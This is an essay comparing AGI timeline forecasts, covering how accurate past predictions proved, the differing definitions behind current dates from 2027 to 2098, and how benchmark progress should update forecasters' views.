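Todd's forecasts were part of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. On FrontierMath, he was more optimistic than most of them, but progress was still much faster than he predicted. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted a score of 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average in all three groups. AI reached 53 percent a year before that date.

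Later forecasts from the panel had the same problem. In April 2026, the best published 80 percent time horizon on METR's tasks was about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR had evaluated that model in March, so the experts were partly underestimating what existing models could do.

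Forecasts that were too early are also easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also lists someone who gave 60 percent odds that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. It didn't happen. But Todd reports that in December 2024, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it came nine months after the end of 2025 and about 28 years before the researchers' median estimate.

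Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now.

### What the current forecasts predict

The dates people give now run from 2027 to 2098, and hardly any two refer to the same thing.

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when an "automated coder" will exist. They say one exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

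One of their methods can be checked by hand. It uses the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now and about 20 when the automated coder arrives, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

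The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody knows well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. The same calculation gives spring 2029 if the starting value is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

One reader of the update raised a more basic objection. An uplift of 20 describes people working with AI, and if the AI still needs a person for some small but essential part, the company can't fire everyone, however large the uplift gets. The group deals with this in its full model by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That may well be true, but the growth of the uplift isn't evidence for it.

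Leaders of AI laboratories usually forecast something broader than coding ability. At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI, by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

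The investor Nathan Benaich ends the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report*, published the same month, with "AGI 2027", but he doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this will make the prediction hard to grade. Benaich grades his own predictions every year. Of his ten for the previous year, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines "weakly general AI" as a single system that can pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. For the full version, the system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, do well on exam and programming benchmarks, and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the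 weak version and October 2032 for the full one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a harder target. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050.

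Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 makes the forecast date earlier. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80 percent, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75 percent chance by 2065. That makes the overall chance about 60 percent by 2065, so it passes 50 percent around 2057. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from a whole panel.

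The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the December 2024 survey, which covers 1,580 researchers and was not published until September 2026. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation by 2098. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less.

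| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its programmers | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
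| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent of the 103 researchers surveyed by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. AGI here meant a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

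### Definitions and views on pace

To separate the two causes of the spread, we can look for forecasts that differ in only one of them:

| Comparison | What changes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak and full general AI | Definition | 4 years |
| AI Impacts 2024, every task and every occupation | Definition and wording | 56 years |
| Panel's experts and superforecasters on AGI | Forecasters | 3 years |
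| Panel's superforecasters and public on 8-hour software tasks | Forecasters | 9 years |
| AI Impacts, every task, 2016 and 2024 | Year of the survey | 19 years |

The 56-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is odd. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can also do all the tasks in any occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people in the 2023 round. Nobody therefore had to reconcile the two answers. Perhaps people think of their own research when they hear "task", and of surgeons and plumbers when they hear "occupation". Either way, the date changes by half a century depending on the wording, so it isn't a precise estimate.

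Definitions matter much less in the dispute between Kokotajlo and the expert panel. His date for the automated coder is 22 years before the panel's date for AGI, and coding is clearly the easier target. But in early 2026 Kokotajlo expected only about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Using the panel's definition would have made their dates only a year or two later. The other twenty years come from a disagreement about what happens once AI can write software by itself.

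Since August, the group has also made its dates conditional on companies going as fast as is technically possible, so a long government-imposed pause wouldn't prove them wrong.

Individual forecasters change their timelines quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and ten months later he said two to three. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), so his dates are partly advocacy.

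### Fast benchmarks and distant dates

A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still not expect AGI until 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about Lifland and the company Mechanize, whose AGI dates differ largely because they disagree about how much can be learned from benchmarks.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the results are easy and cheap to check. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent. Much of research is hard to check, so success at these software tasks may not carry over.

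The abilities AI still lacks are another reason to forecast a late date for AGI. Hassabis lists continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems, and 52.4 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Researchers can't predict from benchmark curves when that breakthrough will come, although Hassabis clearly thinks it will be soon.

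Requiring AI to meet the standard in every occupation also pushes dates back. Suppose there are 300 desk occupations, and AI has a 99 percent chance of meeting the standard in each. If the chances were independent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of meeting the standard in all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real occupations have a lot in common, so the true figure would be higher, but the last few could still take years.

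These reasons protect a late date only if the forecaster really holds them. Suppose that Paula gives AGI by 2035 a 20 percent chance. She thinks a huge jump in benchmark scores this year has a 60 percent chance if AGI is coming by 2035 and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If the jump happens, her forecast should become:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Her estimate should rise from 20 percent to 60 percent. Quentin also starts at 20 percent, but he thinks benchmarks provide no evidence about AGI, so he considers the jump equally likely in both cases and can stay at 20 percent.

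Many real forecasters seem closer to Paula. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines after 2030 also tended to forecast slower gains on benchmarks. Where scores have risen much faster than these forecasters expected, they can't keep the same date and say afterwards that benchmarks never mattered.

The defence fails when the distant date is itself for a benchmark. The expert panel's median date for 80 percent success on eight-hour software tasks was 2030. The experts expected the horizon to double about every seven months until the end of 2026, reaching 3.4 hours. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings beyond that, so a date of 2030 means that each doubling after 2026 would take about 29 months or more, up from seven. The two medians may come from different people, but anyone who holds both needs a reason to expect a sharp slowdown in 2027. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months,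 the rate the UK AI Security Institute measured, it would grow from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours in about six months.
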